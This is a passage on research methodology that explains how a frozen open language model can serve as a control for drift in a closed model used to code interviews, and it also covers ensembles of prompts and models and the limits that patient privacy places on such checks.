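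In a study that lasts for years, a frozen open model can serve as a control for a closed one. Suppose the true event rate is 20%, the open model has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and the closed model has 95% for both. The measured rate would be 26% with the open model and 23% with the closed one. If the true rate rose to 25%, both figures would rise, to 30% and 27.5%. If the true rate stayed at 20% but the closed model's specificity fell to 90%, its figure would rise to 27% while the open model's stayed at 26%. Researchers would then suspect that the closed model had changed, rather than the event rate.

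This comparison is less reliable if the interviews change. For example, rewording the questions could affect one model more than the other. The group would need people to read some of the new interviews before deciding which model to trust.

Researchers can also combine the answers of several models. Camuffo and colleagues recommend treating models like several human coders, with more than one prompt, repeated runs and a panel of models. They cite a study of business plans in which combined labels matched experts' judgements more closely than individual labels did. However, using three prompts, three runs and three models on 1,000 interviews would take 27,000 requests. If any of the models is closed, researchers also could not repeat the work exactly once its provider retired it.

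If a hospital doesn't allow researchers to send patients' records to a closed model, they could run the sensitivity check on invented transcripts, or on those of patients who have agreed to it. Invented transcripts may leave out the confusing answers that cause most errors. Patients who agree may also differ from those who don't, so the results might not apply to everyone in the study.
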